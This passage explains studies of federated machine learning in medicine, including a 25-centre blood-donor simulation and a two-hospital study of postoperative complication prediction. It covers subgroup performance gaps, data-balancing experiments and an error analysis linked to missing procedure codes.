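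Some recent studies of medical federations report more than an average. In a simulated federation of 25 English blood-donor centres, *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* reports that 24 centres did better with the federated model than with their own. The remaining centre did slightly worse, and it had the best local model, with an AUC of 0.898. The standard deviation across centres fell from 0.029 to 0.020, though both figures include sampling noise.

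*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports results by sex, race, age and type of surgery at two Florida hospitals. Performance differed significantly between women and men for sepsis, cardiovascular complications and blood clots at both hospitals. It also differed by race for deaths in hospital at both and for sepsis at one. It was lower for heart, chest and brain surgery than for other kinds. A model trained on the pooled data showed similar patterns, which suggests that federated training did not cause them. The sizes of the differences are in a supplement, not the main text, and with 22,332 test surgeries at the larger hospital, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

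Ren and colleagues also tried cutting the larger hospital's training data to the size of the smaller one's. Performance dropped markedly at the larger hospital and rose only slightly at the smaller, where the AUC for long stays in intensive care went from 0.87 to 0.89. They advise against balancing the data this way and suggest adapting the shared model at each hospital instead.

The researchers learned more about the cause by examining individual errors. A model trained only at the larger hospital wrongly predicted a long intensive-care stay for 267 surgeries at the smaller one, and the federated model corrected these errors. In 45 per cent of those cases the record lacked the code for the main procedure, compared with 5 per cent of the larger hospital's training records. The study used past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions, and it cannot show what harm the remaining errors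 would have done to patients.
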